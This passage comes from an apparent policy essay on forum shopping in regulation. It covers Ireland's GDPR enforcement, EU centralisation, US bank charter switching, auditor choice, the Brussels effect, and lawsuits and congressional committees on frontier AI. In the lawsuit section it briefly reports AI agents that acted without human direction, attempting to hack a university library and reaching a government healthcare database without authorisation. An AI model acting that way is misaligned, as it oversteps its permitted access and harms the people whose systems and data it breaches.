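Counting fines has a similar weakness. For 2024, Zenner and Koomen count 416 fines from Germany's authorities, 281 from Spain's and 140 from Italy's, but fewer than ten from each of twelve other member states. Ireland issued only a few, but they totalled €652 million. By early 2026, its fines since 2018 came to about €4 billion, more than any other country's. Ireland's defenders also note that a case against a company like Meta has to withstand years of appeals, while most small domestic fines do not.

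Draft decisions are better evidence because they show what Ireland would have done alone. A lead authority must share its draft with the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.

| Case | Ireland's draft fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's explanations to users, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
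| Facebook's and Instagram's legal basis for personalised advertising, January 2023 | €46–59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In these three cases alone, the other authorities added about €1.7 billion in fines, over 40% of Ireland's total. Companies' ability to choose Ireland probably weakened enforcement, and the other authorities' right to object partly offset this, but slowly. noyb filed the complaints about advertising on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decision came more than four and a half years later.

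Ireland has been tougher on AI, which suggests that a regulator slow to fine companies may still be willing to stop a new product. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish commission said it had received too little information. A year later, at the commission's request, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. In August 2024 the commission took X to the High Court over the training of its Grok model, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

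Later changes could reduce what a company gains from having a slow regulator. In January 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that the European Data Protection Board can order Ireland's data protection authority to investigate further. A regulation adopted that year sets a deadline of 15 months for most cross-border investigations, which can be extended by 12 months for complex ones. It applies from April 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it will speed up investigations.

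### Giving enforcement to the Commission

The EU's newer digital laws rely less on the home country's regulator. Zenner and Koomen describe the Commission's powers over the largest platforms and general-purpose AI models as a response to the failures of decentralised enforcement. They argue that a single, well-resourced regulator could remove forum shopping, but doubt that the Commission is independent enough for the role.

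The evidence comes from other laws. In 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, after the United States threatened tariffs. In early 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen reportedly ordered a delay to a fine against Google that the competition department had already prepared. The Commission also negotiates trade and security with the United States, which objects to its fines.

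Under the GDPR, other authorities could object when Ireland proposed a small fine. No national authority can overrule the AI Office in that way if the Commission is lenient with a frontier developer. A single regulator prevents companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it also means that a company or foreign government needs to influence only one.

Zenner and Koomen propose turning an existing EU executive agency into an independent Digital Enforcement Agency, with powers over general-purpose AI developers, during the 2028–2034 EU budget period. They expect resistance from Ireland, which wants to keep its role as host to most of the American platforms, and from the Commission, which welcomes centralisation mainly when it gains the powers itself.

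### Banks that changed regulator

American banks can change regulators by exchanging a state charter for a national one, or the reverse. Some of these regulators rely on fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose money when a bank leaves.

Richard Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003) found that banks that switched between federal regulators in the 1980s and 1990s generally earned higher returns afterwards without becoming more likely to fail. This fits a benign explanation, in which regulators specialise and a bank that changes its business moves to the regulator that best understands the new business.

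*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) found that banks received better ratings after they switched, which suggests that supervisors reward newcomers. This is compatible with Rosen's result, because Rosen measured how the banks performed, while Rezende measured how supervisors judged them. Generous ratings still weaken oversight, because supervisors use ratings to decide which banks need closer attention.

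The best-known switch came in March 2007, just before the financial crisis, when the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months and sold itself to Bank of America the next year. It had made many of its riskiest loans before the switch, so the new regulator did not cause the collapse and had little chance of preventing it.

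In 2010 Congress abolished the agency and restricted switching between regulators. A bank under a formal enforcement order can now change its charter only if the new regulator has a plan to deal with the problem and the old one does not object. Banks can still choose a regulator that suits their business, but it is much harder to leave one that has found something wrong.

### Choosing an auditor

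A frontier developer can't choose between California's regulator and New York's, but it may be able to choose a private auditor. Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient. Illinois requires annual audits by an independent third party, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators.

This problem was serious in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants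 they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But that difference should make a lenient AI auditor harder to catch, which strengthens the case for having a public body assign auditors.

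### The California and Brussels effects

When rules depend on where a company sells, the strictest market may raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards, which other states and eventually the federal government followed. The law professor Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide.

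In the example with countries A, B and C, a company that sells one version everywhere pays €10 million to meet A's rules. If it left A, it would pay only €6 million to meet B's. It stays if its business in A earns more than the extra €4 million, and customers in B and C then get the safer product too. If that business earned only €3 million, the company would leave. If separate versions were cheap to make, it would sell the safer one in A and the cheaper one elsewhere.

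Bradford's conditions follow the same reasoning. The market must be large, and its government must have strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. The rules must cover something companies can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to local consumers. Running a separate version for other markets must also be difficult or expensive.

Frontier AI meets the last condition for some duties better than for others. When a developer publishes a safety framework for Californians, everyone can read it, and a pre-release test covers the same model wherever people use it. By contrast, a confidential report to the AI Office isn't available outside the EU, and a developer can disable a product in one region while still offering it in another.

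New York and Illinois adopted California's template and added duties, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Weaker rules would have gained them little, because no developer could have escaped California's SB 53 by moving to either state. The states could still use tax breaks to compete for offices and data centres, but that would not change the safety rules.

### Delayed and withheld releases in Europe

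Several companies have released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, or not at all:

- Google launched Bard in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU that July.
- Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the American public in July 2023 and to the EU in May 2024.
- Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, having blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay.
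- Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its open Llama 3.2 model, released in September 2024, excluded individuals and companies based in the EU.

None of these delays is forum shopping, because the companies gave up European customers for a time instead of finding a more lenient authority to approve the product. The delays are also poor evidence about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The companies that gave a legal reason mostly cited data protection or competition rules. Apple and Meta were in dispute with the EU over those rules and had an interest in showing voters what they would lose under regulation.

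The delays show the limits of the Brussels effect. A company that can keep a product out of Europe does not have to apply European rules to the version it sells elsewhere. Most delays were short, which suggests the market was too valuable to abandon.

Whether such a delay weakens oversight depends on what happens in the meantime. Google gave Bard's users more information and more control over their data before its European launch, so the pressure improved the product in that case. Withholding a model from Europe reduces the risk to users there, though attackers elsewhere can still use the model against them.

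### Companies that turn to Congress

Developers that lost in state legislatures have asked Congress for a national rule. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this kind of move venue shopping. It differs from a bank choosing its regulator through its charter, because a company cannot make Congress decide and has to win over the House, the Senate and normally the president.

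So far this has not weakened oversight, since none of the preemption bills has passed.

A company facing many state lawsuits can want uniform rules without wanting weak ones. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to Florida's suit by calling for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But calling for an industry-wide rule is also a convenient response to a lawsuit when no such rule is close to passing.

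### The suit to halt frontier development

Advocates have gone to court while Congress debates. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the suit. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

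Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general statute as Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI. It lists attacks that AI agents carried out without human direction, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

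The nonprofits had good reasons to choose a California court. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the state's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs seek a court order if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss as grounds to sue under the law in 2023. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that an advocacy group cannot gain the right to sue in federal court merely by spending money to oppose something.

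The companies may also struggle to move the case to federal court. Several are headquartered in California, and defendants sued in their home state usually can't move a case merely because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere. All the conditions for forum shopping are therefore present.

Other plaintiffs have chosen other courts. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Florida asked the judge in its existing suit to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. Claims Journal reports that they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

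OpenAI has to win all of these cases, because its opponents need only one order that survives appeal. Suppose ten judges, in the cases brought by Florida, the eight states and the nonprofits, each have a 10% chance of granting such an order and decide independently. The chance that at least one grants it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But judges read one another's decisions, so an early defeat for the plaintiffs would probably lower the chance in the remaining cases.

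The lawsuits may have strengthened oversight before any judge has ruled. After Florida's September filing, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The hacking incidents and the other investigations had also put pressure on the company, so it is hard to know how much the filing contributed to the pause.

A court order could be a poor substitute for legislation. The order the nonprofits want depends on how capable a system is, but a more capable model could have much better safeguards than the one it replaces. The judge would have to decide how to measure capability without help from a technical agency. The order would also bind only the five companies, so their competitors could continue.

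Advocates had few other ways to get a binding limit. Congress had not passed one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29, asks for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes. If the suit fails, developers will face no fewer restrictions than before.

People who object to a slowdown can go to court as well. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a case in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. These plaintiffs and those seeking a slowdown could both win without subjecting the companies to conflicting orders. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so each company could still slow down by its own decision or because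 a judge ordered it to. The greater danger to safety is that companies might stop discussing a joint pause for fear of being sued.

### Which committee in Congress handles AI

Members of Congress can also choose a forum through how they draft a bill. The Senate usually sends a bill to the committee that handles the bill's main subject, while the House often sends a bill to several committees. A bill that gives power to the Commerce Department will therefore tend to go to a different committee than one about court liability or the Department of Homeland Security. A sponsor who expects a committee's chair to oppose a bill can sometimes rewrite it to avoid that committee.

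In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, Faisal (2026) says the *New York Times* reported in late November that disputes between committees were slowing AI legislation. Faisal blames these disputes, more than disagreement about policy, for the lack of a law. This is hard to accept because the parties still disagree about preemption, and the Democrats may lack the votes to pass a bill alone, whichever committee writes it. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote in a letter of November 19 that his party would hold at most 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster.

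Several senators want a new committee on AI. Keith (2026) reported in September, in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed one that could subpoena executives and examine their companies' finances, according to Faisal. In his letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper suggested that a select committee could "complement" the existing ones. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees.

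In 1946, when nuclear energy was a new technology, Congress gave a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, control over nearly all nuclear legislation. This avoided disputes over jurisdiction, but the committee became one of the industry's strongest supporters, and critics of nuclear power had no other committee in Congress to turn to. Baumgartner and Jones found that the critics made progress by taking their case to the courts, the states and other committees. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

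Forum shopping strengthened oversight of nuclear power because it gave critics a way around a committee that was too close to the industry. An AI committee with exclusive control over legislation could create the same problem. If bills needed its approval as well as that of the existing committees, opponents would have another place to block them. A committee with subpoena power but no control over bills would avoid both problems, though it could not settle which existing committee should write the law.
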